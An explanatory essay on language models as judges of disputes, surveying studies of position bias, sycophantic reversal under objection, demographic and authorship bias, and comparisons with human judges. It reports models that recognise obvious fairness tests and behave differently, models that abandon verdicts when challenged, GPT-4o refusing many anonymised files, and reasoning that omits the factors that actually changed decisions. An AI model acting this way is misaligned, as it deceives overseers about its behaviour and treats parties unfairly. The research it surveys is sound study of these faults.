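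Padolsey points out in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that a model receives the operator's rules and the material it is judging as one stream of text. The model may therefore treat a party's submission as an instruction as well as an argument, although models are getting better at keeping to the role the operator gives them.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. But the audit measures unprompted praise, agreement and apology in general. It doesn't test whether a model keeps its verdict when the losing side objects.

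An operator can avoid much of the trouble by not letting anyone argue with the judge after the ruling. Refusing all objections would be unfair, because some are right, and the models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Side-by-side comparison kept most of this benefit and produced the largest surplus of corrected answers over spoiled ones, 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for the blunt assertion. So an objection should work roughly like an appeal, starting a new session in which the model sees the objection next to the winning party's reply and has no earlier ruling of its own to defend or abandon.

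### The same quarrel in another voice

People also differ in how they tell a story. A tenant is likely to write "I hoovered every week", and a letting agent "the tenant states that she vacuumed weekly". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of this kind of difference on 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong.

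Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some versions made trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather, while others changed the point of view or added a line meant to win or lose sympathy. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 then assigned blame to the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or declined to give a verdict.

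Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. When the models judged each original post three times, their verdicts differed on 8.3 per cent of the posts. A single new run would depart from the majority of those three verdicts less often than that, so even the trivial edits probably had a slight effect. Changes in point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts, and the third-person versions altered 27.3 per cent.

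That figure overstates how often a different narrator would reverse a lawsuit. Across all the rewrites, 42 per cent of the changed verdicts still blamed the narrator or still cleared them, for example by moving from "the other person" to "neither". The new versions also dropped the forum's own language, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault?", and the third-person ones called the narrator "the main person". Some of the effect may therefore come from a change in the question or from stilted prose. Still, trivial edits to the text changed the models' verdicts much less often than changing who told the story.

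Appeals for sympathy changed 10.8 per cent of verdicts, and not always in the writer's favour. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator, so the models were not simply favouring whoever wrote to them. A tenant who insists on her innocence might do worse than one who sounds doubtful, even if the condition of the carpet is the same.

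Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the answer format, which the operator controls. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into a separate system message, or gave no instructions and let the model reply freely. All three formats produced the same verdict for only 35.7 per cent of model-case pairs. The free replies account for much of the disagreement. About a fifth of those on the unaltered posts contained no verdict, and another model had to infer one from the rest. The sample was also weighted heavily towards cases where blame was shared or absent, which were the least stable. When the researchers used unaltered posts to compare three formats that all required a verdict, all three agreed about 65 per cent of the time, which is still low and is the more relevant figure for a tribunal.

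Layout can matter more than voice. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, the code that produces headings and bullet points. The score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, so easier reading alone doesn't explain the models' strong preferences.

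The evidence on length is less clear. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdict in any of 21 models. But when Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one.

An operator can easily standardise layout by stripping the formatting from both sides' submissions and setting a word limit, but narration is harder. A form with fixed questions would help, but having another model rewrite everyone's story in the same neutral third person would add that model's choices to the case file.

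### Which side comes first

One party's submission has to come first, and the order can affect which one a language model favours. In Padolsey's tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the second of two options about 61 per cent of the time overall. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference but did not remove it. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

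Other researchers report that position bias has nearly disappeared, but their figures are averages, in which leans in opposite directions cancel out. Soumik found an average lean of 0.04 or less in all five models, and Norman and colleagues found 0.004 in Claude Opus 4.6. If a model favoured whichever side came first in 15 of 100 disputes and whichever came second in another 15, its average lean would be zero, yet reversing the order would change 30 verdicts. When Norman and colleagues counted individual verdict changes in 16 models, the median rate was 9 per cent on a set of chatbot answers and 17 per cent on a harder set with objectively correct answers.

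A model's lean also changes from task to task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of Yagubyan's 29 comparisons. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared summaries, position swayed it in 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse on that task, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one, although Norman and colleagues had measured a lean of just 0.041 for it elsewhere. A deposit scheme would therefore learn little from published rankings and would have to test its model on deposit disputes.

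Repeating the same prompt will not reveal the problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B was among the most repeatable judges they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest lean, at 0.192. They switched off built-in reasoning in several of the newer models, so those models might do better in normal use.

### Hearing every case in both orders

The usual remedy is to run each case twice, once with the landlord first and once with the tenant first, and accept the verdict only if both runs agree. This prevents either party from winning because of its place in the file. It doubles the computing cost, but that cost is trivial next to the £300 at stake.

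A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on questions with known answers. Repeating a prompt in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while reversing the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. Where a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right only 60 to 69 per cent of the time. Larger models would do better, but reversing the order does not remove a judge's preference for bullet points or the advantage of having the better advocate.

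It is harder to decide what to do when the two verdicts differ. If the server's output is repeatable, a third run won't help, because it has to put one party first and will reproduce one of the earlier results. Soumik counted these cases as ties, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human ratings by 4.7 percentage points on one set of comparisons, but some of those comparisons really were ties. A deposit dispute has to end with somebody getting the money, and splitting it would give half the claim to a landlord whose weak case had only confused the model.

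As with votes that split across wordings, the scheme could instead hold that the landlord has not proved the claim. Suppose the verdict depends on the order in 170 of 1,000 disputes. Tenants would win all 170, compared with about 85 if the scheme ran each case once with the order chosen at random. That would be fair if a split meant the evidence was evenly balanced, but it may only mean that the case is too difficult for the model. The questions Shaik and colleagues used had right answers, and the models' verdicts still changed with the order. A landlord with a clear photograph of spilt wine shouldn't lose because the model finds the case too difficult.

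Sending the 170 to a human adjudicator avoids this, but the scheme would still need adjudicators for a sixth of its caseload. Shaik and colleagues suggest a way to skip some of the second runs. They used a simple statistical model to score each case's risk of flipping from the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. When a case that would flip was compared with one that wouldn't, the first got the higher score between 62 and 85 per cent of the time. This method requires access to the weights, and it would miss some of the disputes where the verdict depends on the order. Since the second run costs so little, a deposit scheme would do better to run every case twice and spend its money on the adjudicators.

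## Whether models treat parties and groups alike

An operator can test whether a tenant's name affects the verdict in a deposit dispute by running the case twice and changing only the name, say from Clarke to Khan. This is as easy as running it twice with the parties in a different order. If the verdict changes, and would not have changed on an identical second run, the name caused the change. Researchers have run this kind of test with tens of thousands of invented people, mostly job applicants. The results vary with the model, the country and how much detail accompanies the name. These tests cover only one of the things people mean when they call a judge impartial.

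### Three meanings of impartiality

Some people call a judge impartial if the judge has nothing to gain from the verdict. A language model has no such interest, but it can still favour a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models favoured AI itself. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10 per cent.

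Others mean that the judge ignores irrelevant features of a person, such as the surname Khan. A paired test measures this directly.

A third group takes impartiality to mean that the judge makes mistakes equally often for different kinds of people. A judge who ignores group membership can still fail this test, and some versions of the test contradict each other. Suppose landlords bring 100 claims against student households and 100 against retired couples. Half of the student households and a fifth of the couples had damaged the flat. For both students and couples, the adjudicator recognises 80 per cent of the real damage and wrongly finds damage in 20 per cent of the other cases.

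| | Students | Retired couples |
|---|---|---|
| Really caused damage | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly found liable | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly found liable | 10 | 16 |
| Share of liability findings that are right | 80% | 50% |

The adjudicator is equally good at judging both groups, yet half of the couples who lose are innocent, compared with a fifth of the students who lose. For 80 per cent of the losing couples to be guilty, as among the students, the adjudicator could wrongly find against only 4 of the 80 innocent couples, or 5 per cent, while still catching the same 16 guilty ones. An innocent student household would then be four times as likely to lose as an innocent retired couple.

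In general, if b is the share of a group that caused damage, t the share of real damage that the adjudicator recognises and f the share of innocent people wrongly found liable, the share of findings that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If two groups have the same t and f but different b, this share must differ between them, unless the adjudicator never finds against an innocent person. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a Manhattan Institute report, describes this as a conflict between equal rates of false findings and equally trustworthy findings. An adjudicator could still equalise both by recognising less of the real damage in one group, but then landlords with good claims against that group would lose more often.

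This arithmetic is the same whether the adjudicator is a person or a machine. It means that a higher share of wrong findings against retired couples does not by itself prove bias, and that anyone who promises equal accuracy for all groups has to specify which error rate they mean. An adjudicator who corrects the imbalance by applying a different standard to students is no longer ignoring who the parties are.

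### Changing only the name

Economists have long sent employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 language models. Each model considered 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name.

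GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. The gap was 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

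An average gap can hide most of the differences in a model's decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because many favoured the White name. Each profile ran only once, so rounding in the model's arithmetic may explain some of the differences.

Rozado tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision. Half of the decisions were good for the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half were bad, such as an eviction or a deportation. Each model read two different documents, one attributed to a man and one to a woman, then read the same documents with the names and genders swapped. A model that ignored the names and genders would choose women exactly half the time.

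In about 24,000 favourable decisions, the models chose women 56.4 per cent of the time. This implies that in at least 13 per cent of the document pairs, the models chose the woman whichever document carried her name. For unfavourable decisions, they chose men only 51.3 per cent of the time, although they were more likely to blame the man in a relationship dispute. Ethnicity had a tiny effect on favourable decisions and none that Rozado could detect on unfavourable ones. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as being a woman.

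Language models wrote all of Rozado's documents. Making models choose between two people may also exaggerate the effect. Rozado cites earlier research in which models treated men and women nearly equally when they assessed candidates one at a time. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that names used in such tests suggest social class as well as race, so a model that treated Clarke and Khan differently might be responding to either.

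### When the case file becomes realistic

Models that pass a simple paired test can fail when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found almost no difference by race or gender. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to White candidates with the same résumé. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

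Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it remained after they deleted them. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. A deposit scheme that tested its model on two-paragraph disputes could therefore find no gap between groups, yet the model might still show one on real files full of letters and inventories.

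Models do not always favour minorities. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested an ethnicity and a gender. Résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. Some of these details could reasonably matter to an employer, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But in a test of four models where only the applicant's languages differed, the version suggesting a Chinese applicant won most often in all four, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

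The best evidence of equal treatment comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise an obvious test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as tied, and usually described the request afterwards as a test of fairness or bias. The ties are therefore poor evidence of how the models would treat real applicants, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then described the request, unprompted, as a fairness test only about 2 per cent of the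 time, and the researchers still found no significant gap. For hiring, the data were precise enough to rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. They were less precise for loans and medical priority.

This doesn't directly contradict Karvonen and Marks, whose models were older and whose prompts described a particular employer. But even audits of a single model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in its résumé screening, while the other found neither but found discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

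### Who is said to have written it

A paired test can also change the stated author of a document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Each document's text stayed the same, but the filename attributed it to "Sergey", "Chen", ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or nobody. The models gave 10,944 ratings.

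The average effects were small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effects on single documents were larger and went in both directions. Gemini rated Chen's version of an exam answer 0.24 points higher than Sergey's, but rated Chen's version of a book extract 0.35 points lower. Its ratings of the two differed by an average of 0.05 points across all four documents. Claude rated the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival model, but rated the book extract 0.56 points lower.

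Some labels have larger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings of how far four models agreed with statements on public controversies. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, with the largest drop, about 6 percentage points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. That might be a reason to doubt who wrote the statement, but it doesn't affect whether the statement is correct.

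Models also favour a text less when it is labelled "AI-generated". In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 13 models and 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 per cent of the time without labels, 29.8 per cent with correct labels and 64.1 per cent with the labels swapped. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people.

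### A preference for machine-written prose

Models often prefer model-written text when they aren't told who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Žatuchin (2026) re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges.

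Žatuchin tested whether each model especially preferred its own writing. Across 21,828 choices, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An extra preference of 10 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of 3 points could have been missed. So the models mainly shared a preference for machine-written prose.

This could matter a great deal to people who write for themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified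 people who wrote their own résumés. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent, which fits Žatuchin's result.

A tenant might therefore improve her chances by having a chatbot rewrite her letter, but hurt them if she disclosed that it had. A deposit scheme that required parties to disclose AI use could penalise those who did so honestly, unless it kept the disclosure out of the model's prompt.

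### Political lean

Most models give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one in which 24 models took eleven political tests and another in which every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 statements. It also criticises these tests for asking about abstract principles, whereas officials and judges deal with particular proposals and facts.

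*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to vote on 48 Swiss federal proposals after giving them the official booklets, which present arguments on both sides. Models that looked progressive on questionnaires took more centrist positions on these actual proposals. Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would decide a case, and a centrist voting record doesn't prove that it would be neutral between, say, landlords and tenants.

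A model can also favour one side before the verdict, when it summarises or rewrites what the parties said. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to improve people's posts on controversial topics without changing the meaning. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. The shifts correlated moderately with the opinions models expressed when asked directly.

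Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found a similar problem in official records. Models summarised the care records of 617 older people from a London authority, once as written and once with the person's gender swapped. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. An unprejudiced official who read only those summaries could still treat a man and a woman differently. The American Arbitration Association lets the parties check the summaries, which offers some protection, but a party can't see how the model would have summarised the same facts about somebody else.

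### Five models and a broken contract

Models can also disagree about what the law is for. Suppose a joiner has promised to fit a café's counter in June. A hotel then offers an extra £3,000 for the same week, and the café would lose £1,000 by waiting. If the joiner breaks the contract and pays the café £1,000, the joiner is £2,000 better off and the café is no worse off.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you don't. Richard Posner, another judge, called a contract an option to perform or pay. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other person in a way that money alone can't put right.

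Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. All five correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, so poor arithmetic does not explain the disagreement.

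The models' advice also depended on details of the contract and the prompt. When the contract fixed the damages in advance, the models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 still recommended it 100 per cent of the time.

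### A bias or a position

A defender of AI judges can say that GPT-5 and Claude have different legal views, as Posner and Shiffrin do. A judge needs a view to decide a case where the law leaves a question open. If the rule leaves open whether a profitable breach is wrong, both models have kept to the distinctions that the rule makes relevant, so neither is partial by Hooker's test. A consistent view that the parties can discover in advance may even be better than a human judge's unspoken one.

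The opposing argument is that presidents nominated Holmes and Posner as judges, the Senate confirmed them, and colleagues on the bench could disagree with them in public, whereas nobody appointed GPT-5 to settle the theory of contract. If every court used it, a purchasing decision would end a debate that has lasted more than a century. The models' answers also aren't especially firm, since one sentence about acting as an attorney moved two of them a long way in opposite directions. A human lawyer may also give different advice as an advocate than as a judge, but can explain the difference.

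The operator can settle part of this disagreement with a paired test in which the tenant profits from breaking the lease in one version and the landlord profits in the other. A model that permits the breach in both versions is applying a view about contracts, which may or may not be right, but one that permits it only when the landlord profits is partial, even if its choice is described as a legal philosophy.

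Even a consistent view is a fault if the legislature or the parties have chosen a different one. Where nobody has chosen, Rizner suggests that the parties name a "model of record" in their contract. This would at least prevent either side from picking a model after the dispute begins. But few people would realise that by agreeing to GPT-5 instead of Claude they had agreed to a theory of contract. A company that writes its customers' contracts could also pick whichever model suited it. It would be better to state the theory in the prompt, for example that a party may break a contract if it fully compensates the other side, and then test whether the verdicts follow it. The parties could then argue about the theory.

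### Instructions, missing names and edited models

Telling a model to be fair is the simplest remedy but often the least effective. The prompts in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests included instructions not to discriminate, but the gaps still appeared.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in Japanese format. The models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale for the same résumé. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues had more success reducing models' preference for their own writing. They lowered it by between 17 and 63 per cent by telling models to ignore where a résumé came from or by having several models vote.

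Asking for reasons does not reliably help either. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it made the differences between groups slightly larger on average, although some models improved. Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed the decision, and found that it never mentioned either. A model could therefore rule against the Khans because of their name and give only reasons about the carpet.

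Removing the name works better when the name is the only clue. In the Japanese experiment, it almost eliminated the gap between men and women, which was almost guaranteed because the man's and the woman's files were identical without the names. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42 per cent of the files in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

Real files contain other clues. Tan and colleagues found that models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from résumés without names, mainly from the languages listed. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of a college's alumni network could produce a racial gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* notes that human employers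 may also infer gender from a résumé without a name. The opening sentence of a tenant's letter about a carpet could reveal her first language, and an operator can't delete the letter from the file.

Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model while monitoring the results for each group. The operator would need to keep the names in a separate file to check whether people with names like Khan were losing more often.

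The most effective method in these experiments changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model was making a decision, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For one direction, if v is the list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1 and b is the midpoint, the edited list is

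v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if White candidates averaged 3 along the direction and Black candidates averaged −1, every candidate would be set to 1. In the four open models tested, this adjustment reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the candidate's college was the only clue to race. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

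To do this, the operator needs access to the model's weights, and customers of most commercial services don't have it. The operator also has to know what to remove. Karvonen and Marks edited only the distinctions between Black and White and between men and women, so a preference for Mandarin speakers or for machine-written letters might well remain.

People can also use internal edits to strengthen a bias. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 posts by members of the US Congress to find a direction inside a model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Removing or amplifying that direction while the model was writing consistently shifted its output. A landlords' association that ran its own model could try the same with a direction that separates landlords' letters from tenants', without changing the published prompt.

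## How models compare with human judges

Defenders of AI judges respond to all of these faults by saying that people are worse. Irrelevant details sway human judges too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites an experiment in which a roll of rigged dice raised or lowered sentences in the same case. *Women in AI Safety Hackathon Submission* cites studies in which judges gave very different sentences in the same case. The United States responded to this variation in 1984 with mandatory sentencing guidelines, but the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

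If people are that unreliable, a model with many faults can still be an improvement. As Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, the case for robot judges depends on whether they are more accurate than human ones. Comparing the two requires a way of adding up different kinds of error.

### Adding up bias and noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use mean squared error. To find it, take the difference between each judgment and the right answer, square it, and average the squares. The result always splits into two parts:

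mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the gap between the average judgment and the right answer. Noise is the spread of the judgments around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. If c is the right sentence, x a sentence a judge gives and m the average sentence, then x − c = (x − m) + (m − c). Squaring both sides gives (x − c)² = (x − m)² + (m − c)² + 2(x − m)(m − c). The last term averages to zero, because the sentences above the average cancel out those below it. The first term averages to noise², and the second is bias².

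In an invented example, the right sentence for an offence is 12 months.

| | Average sentence | Spread | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 12 months | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Model | 15 months | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The model does better by this measure, but nearly all of its errors are in the same direction. If the sentences follow a bell curve, about half of the defendants sentenced by the human judges get more than 12 months, compared with 99.9 per cent of those sentenced by the model. Over 1,000 defendants, the human judges' sentences are too long by a total of about 1,600 months for some people and too short by a total of about 1,600 months for others. The model's sentences are too long by a total of about 3,000 months and almost never too short.

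The model does better on squared error because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. About 7 per cent of the judges' sentences exceed 18 months, compared with 0.1 per cent of the model's. Without squaring, the average size of the error is nearly the same, at 3.2 months for the judges and 3.0 for the model. Choosing between them therefore depends on whether it is worse to take six extra months from one person or one extra month from each of six people.

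A court can remove the model's bias if it knows that the right answer is 12 months. Subtracting three months from every sentence would then reduce the error from 10 to 1. No such correction exists for noise, although anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by running the same case many times and looking at the spread. The obvious substitute for the right answer is the average human sentence, but that may also be wrong. If the human judges averaged 15 months too, their total error would be 9 + 16, or 25, compared with 10 for the uncorrected model.

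Consistency alone doesn't reduce the total error. Suppose human judges differ only because some are harsher than others, and a court picks one at random to hear every case. The noise disappears, but the chosen judge may be harsh or lenient, so the expected squared error is still 16, all of it now bias. Replacing many judges with one model is an improvement only if the model is less biased than a typical judge, as it is in this example.

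### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case, which other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. According to Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *Cyber-U*, the materials contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The researchers varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

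GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, about eight per version, so their result is less certain than GPT-4o's.

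Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, concerned a car accident in either Kansas or Nebraska. Participants had to decide which state's law applied, acting as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota, one of which settles this by a firm rule and the other by a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

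The judges' score probably understates what a court would achieve, since federal judges usually have law clerks to research such technical points. Posner and Saran also counted every departure from the law as an error, though they conceded that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect record, but some other models made mistakes, so an operator can't assume that a given language model would do as well.

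A perfect score on one question of American law is also weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. On questions requiring written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were the right ones. The models had to answer from memory, whereas a real AI judge could consult the statutes, which should help a good deal.

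### Steady on one text, unsteady on two

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a much larger comparison, covering about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided short invented cases, as did laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges. The models' decisions showed far less noise than the people's.

By contrast, GPT-4o was unstable on 43 per cent of appeals that had divided real judges. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* also describes experiments by Carissa Chen, who concluded that models are less stable at interpreting legal texts than many people assume. The kind of case explains part of the difference in results. The car accident case had an answer that a careful reader could derive from the law, whereas the appeals Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used were close cases, where a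 model's verdicts vary most.

How models compare with people also depends on whether the prompt changes. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a study in which people and models made choices about risk and trade-offs. Models repeated their decisions when the scenario was identical, while people varied widely, but models often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the scenario. Rerunning one text will therefore tend to make models look steadier than people, and editing it may do the opposite. Real disputes are more like the edited texts, because different tenants describe a carpet in different words.

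Many comparisons also set disagreement among different people against disagreement among repeated runs of a single model. Comparing different people with different models would be fairer. Yagubyan found that different models agreed on the better of two answers only 76 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for repeated runs of one model. Earlier studies of similar tasks found that people agreed 81 per cent of the time in one setting and 66 per cent in another. The studies used different items, so the comparison is rough, but the figures suggest that most of the models' advantage in consistency comes from using one model everywhere.

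Sympathy did not sway GPT-4o, but other irrelevant details may. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested several models on two biases known from human experiments. The halo effect, in which a person's prestige affects how people judge their conduct, was weaker in the models than in people. The "virtuous victim" effect, in which people see victims of wrongdoing as more moral, was stronger. A victim's likeability could still affect a model's decision even if a defendant's does not.

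### Fidelity to law or loss of equity

These results seem to fulfil an old ambition of legal formalists, who want judges to apply the law's rules and nothing else. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) recounts that, since Jeremy Bentham, formalists have hoped for laws that a machine could apply with perfect reliability and no personal or political bias. If impartiality means ignoring whatever the rule treats as irrelevant, GPT-4o was more impartial than the judges in the war-crimes appeal. A formalist would add that judges who bend the rules out of sympathy will bend them most for defendants who have good lawyers or who remind them of friends.

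Posner and Saran draw the opposite lesson. They write, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They support this by pointing to GPT-4o's resemblance to the students. Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

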